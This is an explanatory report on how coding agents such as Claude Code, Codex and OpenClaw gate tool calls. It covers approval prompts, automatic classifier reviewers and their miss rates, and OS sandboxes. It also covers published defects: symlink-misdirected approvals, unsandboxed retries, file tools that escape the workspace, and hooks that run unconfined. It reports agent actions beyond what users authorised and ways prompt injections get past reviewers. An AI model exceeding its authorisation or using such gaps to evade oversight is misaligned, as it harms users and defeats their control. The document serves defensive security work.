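| One session | Later calls of the same type | The task, and the material the agent has read |
| Permanent rule | Matching calls in every later session | The project and the installed programs as well |
| Whole folder | The project's own settings, and work inside it | Any file in the folder, at the next download |

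The wider scopes are both convenient and risky because they cover calls that nobody has seen yet. Ana might permanently allow `npm test` after reading the project's test script. If a colleague later changes the script, the rule will still allow it to run, even though Ana hasn't read the new version.

Trust in a whole folder is broader still. Adversa AI, a security company, examined the trust prompts of four command-line agents in May 2026. One yes covers a lot, and the user may be thinking of the source code rather than the project's hooks and MCP servers. The agent also asks at the start, when the user often hasn't opened any files.

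A framework can reduce the problem by asking the user to approve each power separately, as Claude Code does for a project's MCP servers. Claude Code also limits trust in the user's home folder to the current session, which avoids a permanent yes covering nearly all of the user's files.

An agent may start subagents to do part of its work, and a framework needs a rule for whether they inherit the first agent's approvals. Wang says an approval should apply only to the agent and session that received it, unless the user's settings extend it. This rule is Wang's own, and Claude Code's settings don't fully specify whether subagents inherit approvals. A user could reasonably want a subagent to inherit permission to run the tests, but would be less likely to want it to inherit permission to publish a release.

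### When nobody can answer

When an agent runs overnight or as a step in an automated build, nobody is there to answer a prompt, so the framework has to refuse the call, wait, or let something else decide. Refusing is the safe default, although it can leave a job half done. Approving every call makes the gate fail open, meaning that actions go ahead when nobody is available to check them.

When Claude Code's classifier refuses an action, the framework returns the reason to the model, which can look for a safer method. After three refusals in a row, or twenty in one session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that in an unattended session it ends the process. Codex also stops a run after repeated refusals.

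Unattended runs can skip the startup questions too. Anthropic describes the folder-trust dialog as part of interactive sessions, and some sessions also skip the separate prompt for a project's MCP servers. Whoever sets up such a job in effect approves every version of the project it downloads. That is reasonable for a company's own repository, but a job that runs on contributions from strangers needs a sandbox and a short list of allowed commands.

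### When the prompt shows the wrong file

An approval is valid only if the action executed is the one the user was shown. *GhostApproval*, published by the cloud security company Wiz on 8 July 2026, reports failures to meet this condition in six coding assistants.

In Cursor and Google's Antigravity, the prompt showed the path of a symbolic link inside the project, but the approved write changed the file the link pointed to. Neither product resolved the canonical path before asking. Amazon Q Developer wrote the file first and then offered to undo the change, so its prompt could not prevent the write. All three vendors have fixed these defects. The table describes the products as they were when Wiz published.

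| Product | Vendor's response | Status on 8 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon Q Developer | Accepted the report, assigned CVE-2026-12958 | Fixed in language server 1.69.0 |
| Cursor | Accepted the report, issued CVE-2026-50549 | Fixed in version 3.0 |
| Google Antigravity | Accepted the report, still considering a CVE number | Fixed on 22 May |
| Augment | Acknowledged the report in February, promised an update | No fix announced |
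| Windsurf | Acknowledged in June a report sent in March | No fix announced |
| Claude Code | Rejected the report as outside its threat model | Current versions warn the user |

Anthropic based its rejection on two decisions by the user, who had confirmed trust in the folder at the start and then approved the edit. It therefore considered a malicious link inside a trusted folder to be outside the threat model, the set of dangers that the product should withstand. Wiz argues that the user cannot make a meaningful decision if the prompt shows a project file but the write reaches another file. In that case, the user has approved a different action from the one the tool performs. Adversa AI calls this class of problem SymJack.

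Anthropic's argument has some merit. A person who trusts a hostile project will probably run its tests or installation script eventually, and those can do as much damage as a misdirected edit. But trusting a folder is a judgement about its contents, and the file at risk was outside it. The second yes doesn't support the argument either, because it was based on a misleading file name. In Wiz's test, the prompt displayed only that harmless name, even though the model's reasoning included the fact that the file was a link to Claude's settings.

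The practical disagreement is now small. Wiz says that from version 2.1.173 onwards, Claude Code resolves links and warns before writing to sensitive files. Anthropic told Wiz on 7 July that the warning had shipped in version 2.1.32 on 5 February, nine days before Wiz sent its report. Yet Wiz's table lists a later version, 2.1.42. Both accounts could be right if the early warning missed some cases, but Wiz doesn't explain the discrepancy.

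### Tying the approval to the action

Weng calls the missing property "consent integrity" and borrows the idea from digital signatures and hardware wallets, where a person must see exactly what they are signing. It has four conditions.

1. A trusted component works out what the person sees from the real action, not from the agent's description of it.
2. The display includes every fact that matters for security, such as where data will go or whether a write leaves the workspace.
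3. The agent can't alter, cover or answer the prompt.
4. Only the action that the person approved can run under that approval.

A prompt that shows a link's name without its target fails the second condition, even if the agent is honest. To meet the fourth condition, Weng's prototype computes a hash, a short fingerprint of the exact action, when the person approves it, and checks that the hash still matches before running anything. In the test, it refused all three actions Weng swapped after approval. Weng rightly presents this as a demonstration that the code works, not as a finding. The prototype assumes two of the harder parts, a way to intercept every action and a display that the agent can't reach.

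Unfortunately, a matching hash doesn't solve the problem of the commit hook, because the command really was the one that the developer approved. Wang's definition separates the two cases. Let G be the permission that the person granted and c a later call. The framework has failed if it runs c without asking again and either of these is true:

- G does not cover c, for example because c comes from another session.
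- G covers c, but E(c, σ), the effects of running c in the current environment σ, includes something outside Perm(c), the effects that G permits.

Wang built a token that records an approval's person, agent, session, tool, arguments, scope and expiry time. A mediator then checks each call against the token. Replaying 118 recorded runs, Wang found that the token stopped every case in which another agent had used the approval or the session did not match. It did not stop test scripts from reading a file the rule had never mentioned, and it changed the result in only one of the 20 commit runs. All the recorded fields were correct in those runs, and the actions beyond the approval came from a program that the approved command had started.

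These results cover one product and about 20 runs for each kind of failure. They also depend on Wang's decision about which effects an approval permits. A developer who installed the commit hook might say that approving a commit also approves the hook, but the token can't detect the hook's effect either way.

Conditions can also change between the approval and the action. In *Boundary-State Control for Tool-Using Language-Model Agents*, Shu (2026) ties a single-use approval to the exact action and to the circumstances that justified it, such as the policy in force and the authority of the person who granted it. The program checks both again just before the action takes effect. Shu tested this on 10,302 actions that agents proposed in a benchmark, with simulated changes that invalidated 4,403 of the approvals.

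| What the program checks | Invalid actions that went ahead |
|---|---|
| Everything, but only at the time of approval | 100% |
| The action again before it runs | 60.5% |
| The circumstances again before it runs | 39.0% |
| Both again before it runs | 0% |

All 5,899 valid actions still went ahead in every version. Weng's hash resembles the version in the second row, so it would miss a withdrawn permission. But 25% of 2,560 attacks from a suite written by other researchers got past Shu's full check, because they changed things that the approval didn't record. Someone still has to list in advance every fact whose change should cancel an approval.

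*Approve the Effect, Not the Tool Call* proposes showing people the effect of a tool call rather than the call itself, because the same call can have different effects at different times. For example, a call that deletes all database rows matching a query will also delete matching rows added after it was approved. The paper's program, EffectGuard, dry-runs risky actions so that people can approve the effect. This should suit databases and email better than shell commands, many of which have no dry-run option.

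Harm can also build up over several steps that are each acceptable. An agent might get permission to read a private file and later get permission to post a summary of it publicly. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) tested an approval prompt that organises the earlier steps around the consequence of the pending one. Reviewers who used it approved fewer unsafe actions and decided faster than those who saw the same evidence as a plain log, but the sample was too small to confirm the difference in approvals.

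### Approval fatigue

An accurate prompt is useless if nobody reads it. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) uses the term "approval fatigue" for people clicking "approve" so often that they stop paying attention. Anthropic's remedy was to let commands run without a prompt inside an operating-system sandbox, which cut the number of prompts by 84% in its internal use. That figure doesn't show whether people read the remaining prompts more carefully.

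Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's August 2026 figures. That alone proves little, since most commands are harmless. But they reject 39% of the plans that the agent presents for approval. The rates may differ because a plan is easier to judge than a shell command, or because users reject plans for reasons unrelated to safety.

Better evidence comes from an experiment that Anthropic commissioned with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, the experimenters replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, which is consistent with fatigue. But fatigue can't be the main explanation, because even fresh testers approved about five in six of the dangerous commands. The testers may have been less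 careful than usual because they were working in a test environment with nothing of their own at risk. Or perhaps most people can't judge a command in the middle of other work, in which case fewer prompts would help only a little.

### Automatic reviewers

The alternative is to use a second model, a classifier, to handle most of the approval prompts. Claude Code's auto mode sorts tool calls into three tiers. Tools that can't change anything run immediately, as do calls that match the user's narrow allow rules. Edits inside the project also run without review, on the grounds that the user can inspect them through version control. Shell commands, web requests and writes outside the project go to the classifier. Auto mode disables allow rules that would permit arbitrary programs, because those rules would let the riskiest commands bypass the classifier.

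The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its tools. The agent's explanations therefore can't sway its decision, and text from a malicious web page doesn't reach it directly. But this also means the classifier sometimes can't tell where a detail came from, such as the number of a job that the agent is trying to cancel. According to OpenAI, the reviewer in Codex does receive tool outputs and the agent's visible updates, so it can check such details, but it also reads text that an attacker may have written.

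Anthropic and OpenAI have both published error rates. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises an independent stress test of auto mode.

| Reviewer | Test | Dangerous actions it allowed | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid testers | One dangerous command each | 86.4% | Anthropic |
| Claude Code auto mode | The same commands | 11% | Anthropic |
| Claude Code auto mode | 52 real actions that went beyond the user's request | 17% | Anthropic |
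| Claude Code auto mode | 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out | 5.7% | Anthropic |
| Claude Code auto mode | 128 deliberately ambiguous scenarios | 81% | Machine Heart |
| Codex auto-review | Synthetic actions that went beyond the request | 9.7% | Trębacz and colleagues |
| Codex auto-review | Synthetic prompt injections | 0.7% | Trębacz and colleagues |

The rows use different test sets, so they can't be used to rank the two products. The 17% comes from about nine actions, and the true rate could easily be 10% or 30%. The 0.7% covers three kinds of attack, and rises to 9.8% when OpenAI adds others, including destructive deletions. OpenAI says most of those extra misses were not serious.

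The 81% is the most worrying number and the hardest to interpret. The scenarios left it unclear what the user had authorised, which is where a reviewer is weakest, and many of the risky changes were file edits that never reached the classifier. The result is therefore a better measure of auto mode as a whole than of the classifier. Anthropic has since strengthened the classifier after tests by Apollo Research, an AI safety company, in which the miss rate on synthetic attacks fell from 12% to 7%.

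Anthropic's account of the 17% miss rate suggests why ambiguity is so difficult. In most of the misses it examined, the classifier had detected the danger but treated something the user had said as permission. A user who wrote "clean up the PR", for example, had not agreed to a forced push, which overwrites the history of a shared branch. But a classifier that treated every such request as too vague would block much legitimate work. Anthropic's compromise uses two stages. The first is fast, and it wrongly blocks 8.5% of harmless calls and misses 6.6% of the 52 dangerous ones. The second is slower and rechecks whatever the first has blocked, which cuts false alarms to 0.4% but raises misses to 17%.

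Two other results are probably weaker evidence for auto mode than they appear. Among sessions flagged by Anthropic's safety systems, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, and those who chose manual approval may have been doing riskier work. Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to run prompt-injection attacks, and none of 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. Trajectory Labs' attacks succeeded only 0.09% of the time against Claude models with no reviewer, so the result mostly reflects the models' own resistance. For GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, auto-review reduced the attack success rate from 19.03% to 5.83%.

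An automatic reviewer is clearly an improvement for users who would otherwise turn off the prompts. Anthropic concedes that it is arguably worse for someone who reads every prompt carefully. It still recommends that humans review high-stakes changes to production systems. The experiment with paid testers suggests that such careful readers are rare.

A reviewer can also judge only what the framework sends it. OpenAI's *Auto-review* states that the Codex reviewer evaluates only actions for which the agent requests permission to cross a boundary. In an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and ran without review. The reviewer saw the other 720 and refused seven.

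## Which tools does an operating-system sandbox cover, and which does it leave out?

The 9,280 actions that ran without review in OpenAI's sample relied on an operating-system sandbox. Such a sandbox confines only processes that start inside it, and Codex and Claude Code both run some of their tools outside it.

### How the operating system confines a command

A sandbox limits what a command's first process can do, and the operating system's kernel applies the same limits to every process that the first one starts. Wiesen, in *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows*, describes this inheritance as the basis of OpenAI's design.

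Suppose the agent runs `npm test`, and a test script tries to change `/home/ana/.bashrc`, a start-up file for Ana's shell. The command contains no path for a path guard to check, but the kernel receives the path when the script tries to open the file, and blocks the write. This works whatever language the script uses and however many programs run between the agent and the script.

On macOS, both products use the built-in Seatbelt sandbox. The framework generates a profile, a list of rules about files and network connections, and runs the command under it. Seatbelt checks the resolved path against the rules, so a rule for `/tmp` has to name `/private/tmp`.

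Linux sandboxing can combine several features. Bubblewrap starts the command in new namespaces, which give it a separate view of the machine. The framework can make the workspace writable and other folders read-only in that view, or leave a folder out. Seccomp filters system calls, the requests that programs make to the kernel. It can block a type of call but can't determine which file a path leads to, so it supplements the other limits. Landlock lets a process give up access to parts of the file tree for itself and its child processes. *Inside the Codex Windows Sandbox* (Vaughan, 2026) lists all three as parts of the Codex sandbox, but OpenAI's *Permissions* now describes Landlock as a fallback for compatibility.

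The two systems also differ in when they apply a rule, as Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment* explains for its sandbox runtime, a separate package that can wrap any program. On macOS, the runtime's built-in write bans also cover repositories that the agent creates during the session, because Seatbelt checks each write as it happens. On Linux, the runtime lists the protected paths once, at launch, and doesn't cover paths created later. Anthropic advises users to review whatever an unattended Linux session created.

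Windows had no ready-made equivalent. Wiesen's team rejected AppContainer, the native sandbox for Windows apps, because it suits programs whose needs are known in advance, but a coding agent may run almost any developer tool. Windows Sandbox, a disposable virtual machine, can't work directly on the user's files and is missing from Home editions. A third mechanism, integrity labels, would have opened the workspace to every low-trust program on the machine.

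The team instead created an identifier that belongs to no real user and gave it permission to write in the workspace. Codex starts each command with a token that makes Windows check every write twice, once against the account and once against a short list of identifiers that includes this one, and both checks must succeed. The setup also explicitly denies the identifier write access to `.git`, `.codex` and `.agents`.

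Blocking the network was harder. The first version pointed the usual network settings at a dead address, but programs can ignore those settings. Windows Firewall couldn't block only the agent's commands while they ran under the user's own account. The current version therefore runs them under one of two dedicated accounts, and the firewall blocks all outgoing traffic from one of the two. Setting this up requires administrator rights. Claude Code has no sandbox for native Windows, so it runs commands there without one.

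### A Codex profile, line by line

By default, a Codex command can read almost any file on the machine and write in the workspace and temporary folders, but it cannot make network connections. Users can change these defaults with permission profiles, a beta feature that combines file and network rules. The following profile for Ana's project uses settings from OpenAI's documentation.

```toml
default_permissions = "ana-app"

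[permissions.ana-app]
extends = ":workspace"

[permissions.ana-app.filesystem]
":root" = "deny"
":minimal" = "read"
glob_scan_max_depth = 3

[permissions.ana-app.filesystem.":workspace_roots"]
".devcontainer" = "read"
"**/*.env" = "deny"

[permissions.ana-app.network]
enabled = true

[permissions.ana-app.network.domains]
"registry.npmjs.org" = "allow"
```

The first line selects the profile. If any configuration file that Codex loads still contains the older `sandbox_mode` setting, Codex ignores the first line and uses the older system, unless a company has imposed its own list of permitted profiles.

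`extends` starts from the built-in `:workspace` profile, which makes the project writable but keeps `.git` and `.codex` read-only. These folders can hold hooks and agent settings, so an agent that could write to them could set up code to run later outside the sandbox. OpenAI recommends extending a built-in profile because one written from scratch may lack this protection. But an ordinary `git commit` has to write inside `.git`, so it should need approval.

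`":root" = "deny"` removes the broad default read access. Without it, a test script could read Ana's other projects and her login keys. `":minimal" = "read"` then restores read access to the folders that common developer tools need, such as `/usr/bin`.

The next three settings concern files inside the project. Commands may read `.devcontainer`, which holds settings for the development environment, but not change it. They may not read any `.env` file. On Linux and Windows, Codex enforces this rule by listing the matching files before the sandbox starts, and `glob_scan_max_depth` limits how deep it searches, here to three levels. A `.env` file below that would presumably stay readable, so Ana should choose a depth that suits her project.

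The network lines let commands reach only the npm package registry. If Ana turned the network on and left out the domain rules, Codex would allow full network access. OpenAI cautions that a domain rule doesn't make the destination trustworthy.

When Codex's rules overlap, the rule for the more specific path applies, and `deny` takes precedence only between rules for the same path. Denying `~/Documents` while allowing writes to `~/Documents/codex` therefore leaves the inner folder writable. Someone who reads "deny wins" in a summary of the rules could easily expect writes to that folder to be blocked.

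A user can also write a policy that the platform can't enforce. For example, Codex's fallback mode for Windows users without administrator rights can't handle every combination of readable and writable subfolders. On all three systems, Codex refuses to run a command if it can't enforce the policy. By default, Claude Code runs commands unconfined if its sandbox can't start, perhaps because bubblewrap isn't installed. The setting `sandbox.failIfUnavailable` makes it exit instead.

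Even a perfectly enforced profile applies only while the command runs. If the agent changes a build script inside the workspace and Ana later runs it in her own terminal, the script has all her permissions. OpenAI therefore advises treating writes to scripts, package hooks and shared folders as sensitive.

### Claude Code's two systems

In Claude Code, the sandbox covers shell commands and the processes they start. The built-in file tools run inside the Claude Code process, where permission rules govern them. The sandbox is off by default, which leaves many users with only the permission rules.

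In August 2025, Freitag, a developer and security practitioner, found that a shell command could still read `.env` after he had denied the Read tool access to it. The Read tool was blocked from opening the file, but Claude Code 1.0.85 didn't compare the files named in a shell command with the Read rules. A command on its built-in list of harmless commands could therefore print the contents of `.env` without a prompt.

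The commands that skipped the prompt appeared to run in a macOS sandbox that blocked writes and network access. The sandbox allowed reads, so it didn't protect the file. When Freitag retested with version 2.0.22, Claude Code prompted him if it detected a denied file in a command.

In later versions, a Read deny rule also applies to shell commands that Claude Code recognises as file commands, such as `cat` and `head`, according to a May 2026 copy of Anthropic's *Configure permissions*. The rule doesn't apply to a script that opens the file itself. Blocking such a script requires the sandbox's own setting, `denyRead`, which has no effect on the Read tool.

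Ana's `.env` file therefore needs protection in both systems, but she may only have to write one rule. When the sandbox is on, Claude Code copies Read deny rules into it. It doesn't copy the sandbox's `denyRead` entries into the Read deny rules.

| What Ana has configured | Read tool | `cat .env` | A test script that opens `.env` |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read deny rule, sandbox off | Blocked | Blocked | Can read it |
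| `denyRead` entry only, sandbox on | Can read it | Blocked | Blocked |
| Read deny rule, sandbox on | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |

The permission system and the sandbox also resolve conflicts differently. The permission system checks deny rules first, so an allow rule can't reopen a folder inside a denied one. In the sandbox's read settings, the rule for the narrower path takes precedence, as in Codex. So the same pair of rules can block the Read tool from a folder that the shell can still read.

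Approval requirements also differ between tools. In the sandbox's auto-allow mode, most sandboxed commands run without a prompt, even if the user has chosen Manual mode. The Edit tool would prompt Ana before changing `src/main.py`, but a shell command could make the same change without a prompt. This is defensible because the change stays in the workspace and version control can usually reverse it, but it will surprise users who chose Manual mode to see every edit.

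When a command fails inside the sandbox, Claude Code may retry it outside. Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool*, from June 2026, described this retry as needing the user's approval. Anthropic's current documentation adds that an existing allow rule for the command is enough. A user who has allowed all `npm` commands to avoid prompts has therefore also allowed them to run outside the sandbox after a failure.

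Users can turn the retry off with `allowUnsandboxedCommands`. Before version 2.1.285, a project's settings could turn it back on, so a downloaded repository could override the user's choice. Anthropic has fixed this, and the retry now stays off if users disable it in their own settings.

### Coverage by tool

The table shows which control governs each kind of tool in the two products, according to the vendors' current documentation.

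| Tool or action | Codex | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Built-in file tools | The sandbox boundary | Permission rules, checked inside Claude Code |
| Shell commands and their child processes | The permission profile, which the operating system enforces | Permission rules before the command starts, then the sandbox if it is on |
| MCP servers | Separate MCP controls | Permission rules for each tool call; a local server process has the user's full access |
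| Hooks | Not mentioned in *Permissions* | Command hooks run with the user's full access |
| Web and browser tools | Separate controls for the browser and for computer use | Domain rules for the WebFetch tool; a prompt for each application in computer use |
| Approved escalations | The approval policy and command rules, outside the sandbox | A prompt, the classifier or an allow rule, then the user's full access |

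The entry for Codex's file tools is the least certain. OpenAI's *Sandbox* says that the sandbox applies to commands, "not just to Codex's built-in file operations", which implies that it covers both. *Permissions*, however, defines profiles as boundaries for local commands and doesn't mention the file tools. Neither page explains whether the kernel or Codex's own code confines these tools. If Codex's own code does, its check could contain the same path mistakes as any other guard.

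Ana can write a Claude Code rule that blocks every tool from a particular MCP server, or that allows only one of them. The rule controls which requests reach the server, but not which files the server opens while answering them.

Both products protect their configuration files because of hooks. In folders that commands may write to, Claude Code's sandbox blocks changes to the agent's settings, MCP definitions, shell start-up files and Git hooks, and no allow rule can exempt these paths. Claude Code protects less of `.git` than Codex does, covering only the hooks and configuration, so commits still work.

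To cover everything in the right-hand column, Anthropic recommends running the whole Claude Code process in a container, a virtual machine or the sandbox runtime. File tools, hooks and local MCP servers then start inside the boundary too. The runtime is still a research preview and takes some care to configure. Claude Code needs to write to its own folder, `~/.claude`, so the user has to allow writes there but block them for the parts that hold settings. Otherwise a session could leave behind a hook that runs unconfined the next time the user starts Claude Code without the runtime.

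Employees can also change some of the rules their company sets. According to the University of Vermont's guide to these controls, updated in August 2026, users can't undo a deny rule in centrally managed settings, but they can add entries that widen the sandbox's read access. The guide therefore recommends managed deny rules for files that Claude should never touch. Anthropic also offers a managed setting, `allowManagedReadPathsOnly`, that ignores any readable paths users add.

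### NVIDIA's recommendations

NVIDIA's AI red team, which tests the company's systems by attacking them, published sandboxing guidance in January 2026 with three mandatory controls and several recommended ones. The next table compares most of these controls with Codex on its default settings and Claude Code with its sandbox turned on.

| Control | NVIDIA's rating | Codex | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
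| Network access only to approved destinations | Mandatory | Off for commands | Commands need approval for each new domain |
| No writes outside the workspace | Mandatory | Blocked for commands, except in temporary folders | Blocked for commands, except in a temporary folder |
| No writes to agent configuration | Mandatory | `.codex` is read-only unless a profile overrides this | Blocked for commands, with no exemptions |
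| No reads outside the workspace | Recommended | Commands can read almost anything | Commands can read almost anything |
| One sandbox for all tools, hooks and MCP servers | Recommended | No | Only if the user wraps the whole process |
| A separate kernel | Recommended | No | Only in a virtual machine |
| A new approval for every exception | Recommended | Can approve for a session | Can approve permanently |

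Both products nearly meet the mandatory list for shell commands. They fall short mainly on the recommended controls and on tools other than the shell. NVIDIA regards the gap in non-shell tools as serious, because the restrictions on writes and configuration files should apply to every operation the agent performs.

Seatbelt, bubblewrap and ordinary Docker containers all run the agent's commands on the user's own kernel, so a flaw in that kernel could let a command escape. A virtual machine addresses this weakness by using a separate kernel. NVIDIA acknowledges that virtual machines add overhead, but says it is often modest compared with the time spent waiting for the model.

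NVIDIA also rejects stored approvals, because one legitimate exception can serve an attacker later. To keep the number of prompts down, it wants exceptions to be rare, and sorts actions into four tiers:

1. Company-wide rules block the most sensitive files, and no user can override them.
2. The agent reads and writes freely in its workspace, apart from configuration files.
3. Specific exceptions cover known needs, such as reading one particular login key.
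4. The framework refuses everything else unless a person approves that instance.

It also recommends giving the agent only the credentials the current task requires, and regularly rebuilding the sandbox so that old secrets and code don't accumulate. In a later post, the same NVIDIA team reports on several agents it assessed over six months. Four failures recurred, including missing network controls and secrets stored as plain text.

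### What a strict sandbox breaks

Software builds routinely need files outside the project. For example, NVIDIA notes that a sandbox may have to read `~/.zshrc` to reproduce the developer's environment. NVIDIA suggests allowing such reads only while the sandbox starts. That should work for shell settings, but not for a compiler that keeps loading shared libraries.

OpenAI ran into the same problem on Windows. The dedicated accounts couldn't read the user's profile folder, and many ordinary commands would have failed, so the setup program grants the accounts read access to that folder and to the Windows and program folders. Wiesen's team made it a design requirement that commands be able to read whatever the user could.

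Anthropic's list of known failures in Claude Code's sandbox includes common development tools. Docker doesn't work in the sandbox. The test runner Jest can hang unless the user turns off its file watcher. Most database drivers can't connect because they don't use the proxy that carries all permitted traffic. On macOS, Git can't reach a server over SSH. `git merge` also fails if it has to replace a protected file.

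The quickest fix for a command that fails in the sandbox is usually to list it in `excludedCommands`, but Claude Code then runs it outside the sandbox with the user's full access. Anthropic prefers allowing access to one more folder or domain where that is enough. It also cautions against excluding a command that takes its instructions from a file in the workspace, such as `docker compose`, because the agent can edit that file.

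Ana's Codex profile would probably need such a repair on the first day. npm caches downloaded packages in `~/.npm`, and the line `":root" = "deny"` blocks access to that folder. Adding `"~/.npm" = "write"` should fix the installation and is far better than removing the sandbox, but it lets the agent write to a folder that all her other projects use.

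## Why do tools that do similar things get different protections?

Outside a sandbox, a file tool has only the checks its developers wrote, and two tools that can do the same damage often have different checks. OpenClaw's file tools are a good example because public advisories describe each of the gaps below.

### Four missing checks in OpenClaw

OpenClaw's `apply_patch` tool can change several files at once and can delete files. GCVE's *GHSA-R5FQ-947M-XM57* (2026), a public database's copy of the project's advisory, explains that the tool was not confined to the workspace when OpenClaw ran without its sandbox. It could therefore write or delete files elsewhere on the machine. GitLab's *CVE-2026-32060* (2026) scores the defect 8.8 out of 10.

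OpenClaw already had a function that made the check missing from the patch tool. The code change behind the fix, mbelinky's *security*, replaced the tool's own path handling with a call to that function. Its tests confirm that a patch can still use an absolute path to a file inside the workspace, but not to one outside it.

A later change, OpenClaw's *fix(security): add optional workspace-only path guards for fs tools*, added two settings. `tools.fs.workspaceOnly` confines the read, write, edit and patch tools, and is off by default. `tools.exec.applyPatch.workspaceOnly` confines only the patch tool. The change's code and help text treated the patch setting as off by default too, but a comment in another file gave the default as on. The advisory and OpenClaw's *apply patch* documentation both give the default as on, so OpenClaw evidently settled on the stricter default.

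The remaining gaps were in sandboxed sessions, where a user can mount other folders alongside the workspace. OSV's *GHSA-h9xm-j4qg-fvpg* (2026) reports that `apply_patch` could still change files in those folders with a workspace-only setting on, because it lacked the check that the other file tools applied to sandbox paths. In the code that introduced the settings, the path function for `apply_patch` returned before reaching the `workspaceOnly` test if the session was sandboxed. The fix adds the missing check to `apply_patch`.

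OpenClaw can also load an image automatically when a prompt mentions its path. According to OSV's *GHSA-9f72-qcpw-2hxc* (2026), this loader lacked the workspace check too, so it could pass images from other mounted folders to the model. The framework opens the file itself while preparing the prompt, without a tool call, so a check on every tool call would have missed it.

OpenClaw fixed the loader in version 2026.2.24, but a separate image tool had the same gap until 2026.3.2. OSV's *CVE-2026-35658* (2026) notes that this tool could read files that other file tools would reject.

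| Defect | Expected rule | Missing check | Configuration needed | Fixed in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-32060, patch tool | Patches stay in the workspace | Workspace check when there is no sandbox | Patch tool on, sandbox off | 2026.2.14 |
| CVE-2026-32007, patch tool | Workspace-only mode keeps patches out of other mounted folders | Workspace check on sandbox paths | Sandbox, patch tool and a workspace-only setting on; a writable mounted folder outside the workspace | 2026.2.23 |
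| GHSA-9f72-qcpw-2hxc, images in prompts | Workspace-only mode keeps the loader out of other mounted folders | Workspace check before loading | Sandbox and `tools.fs.workspaceOnly` on; a mounted folder outside the workspace; a model that accepts images | 2026.2.24 |
| CVE-2026-35658, image tool | Workspace-only mode keeps the image tool out of other mounted folders | Workspace check before reading | `tools.fs.workspaceOnly` on; a mounted folder outside the workspace | 2026.3.2 |

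The three sandbox defects affected only people who had turned on extra protection.

The severity scores don't rank these defects very sensibly. GitLab's *CVE-2026-32007* (2026) gives the patch tool's sandbox defect 6.8, two points below the earlier one, which is reasonable given how many settings it needed. But on a newer version of the scale, OSV gives the patch tool's defect 7.6 and the image loader's 8.9, even though the loader could only reveal pictures and the patch tool could overwrite files. The loader scored higher partly because the scorers assumed it was easier to exploit and required no prior access.

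### A shared function without a shared enforcement point

OpenClaw's developers wrote the workspace check as a shared function, but they still had to add a call to it in every tool. The change that introduced the settings wrapped the read, write and edit tools in separate branches of the code. The wrapper inspects an argument named `path`, so it couldn't work for the patch tool, whose paths are inside the text of the patch. The developers wrote separate code for the patch tool but didn't write any for the image routes.

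Read, write, edit, patch and the two image routes are six ways to open a file. If each can run with or without the sandbox, there are twelve combinations, and a developer who overlooks one leaves a gap. A shared enforcement point would apply the same check to every route before it reached a file. A developer could still write a tool that opened files directly, but it would be an obvious exception in the code.

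The patch tool was probably the easiest to overlook because OpenClaw groups it with the shell tool. Its settings are under `tools.exec` with the shell tool's, and a rule that allows the shell tool implicitly allows `apply_patch`. A developer adding a limit to "the file tools" could easily miss a tool configured as a kind of command.

A drawback of sharing a function is that a mistake in it can affect every tool that calls it. OpenClaw's change also relaxed the common function, which had refused every symbolic link and now accepts links whose targets stay inside the workspace. The new rule is sensible, but it changed the behaviour of every tool that called the function, so a mistake in the rule would have affected them all.

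### Tools added after the check

A framework with a sound path guard can still gain an unguarded tool later. joe-b-security's *Improving a Coding Agent Harness* describes this happening in mini-coding-agent, a small open-source framework. The developer had added five tools for reading code, which find where a name is defined, find where it is used, outline a file, read a single function, and list related files.

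The framework's existing `path()` method checked that a path lay inside the workspace. The new tools walked through folders and opened files with their own code, without this check. Four tests confirmed that the tools could search and read outside the workspace. joe-b-security attributes the gap to people naturally concentrating on making a tool work when they build it.

The repair was a factory, which is code that creates other parts of a program. It receives the workspace folder once, when the agent starts, and prevents later code from replacing it. Each code-reading tool then goes through the factory, which checks the path and removes any results from outside the workspace. The module is about 120 lines of Python.

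joe-b-security claims that no code path can now forget the check. That is true only of tools that use the factory, and a sixth tool could bypass it just as the first five bypassed `path()`. The post also claims that the model can't learn what exists outside the workspace. In its own demonstration, the file listing still displayed a link to an outside file, and the error from the read tool revealed that the link led outside. The factory did keep the contents from the model, which matters more.

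Eclipse Theia, an open-source platform for building code editors, had a more serious version of the problem. OSV's *CVE-2026-82217* (2026) reports that the file-change tools in its Agent Mode did not check whether a path was inside the workspace, so they could write or delete files outside it with the permissions of the account running Theia's server. Agent Mode also applied writes without asking for confirmation. The defect was present from version 1.73.0 until the fix in 1.75.0.

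zenniskayy (2026), in *[Eclipse Theia] Remote Code Execution via AI Agent-Mode workspace-escape file write*, traced it to five tools that called a function named `resolveRelativePath`. That function has no workspace check. A stricter one, `resolveToUri`, was in the same source file, but the names give a programmer no hint about which is safer. zenniskayy calls the defect an incomplete fix without establishing whether the tools or the stricter function came first, so the tools may not have been late additions. Either way, the remedy is to route all five through a checked function. zenniskayy also recommends repeating the check where Theia finally writes the file, which would contain any future tool whose developer forgets it.

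As with tools, new settings can be added without updating the check that should cover them. OpenClaw has a tool that lets a model change the framework's configuration, and its developers kept a manual list of settings the model must not change. OSV's *GHSA-cwj3-vqpp-pmxr* explains that the list was not updated as the configuration grew, so the model could change sensitive settings missing from it. If the developers had listed the permitted settings instead, failing to update the list would have blocked harmless changes until someone reported the problem.

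### A second route to the same files

Frameworks often have two ways of doing the same job, and fixing one can leave the other unfixed. OpenClaw's patch tool had separate code for sandboxed and ordinary sessions. Version 2026.2.14 fixed the code for ordinary sessions, but the gap in the sandboxed code remained until version 2026.2.23.

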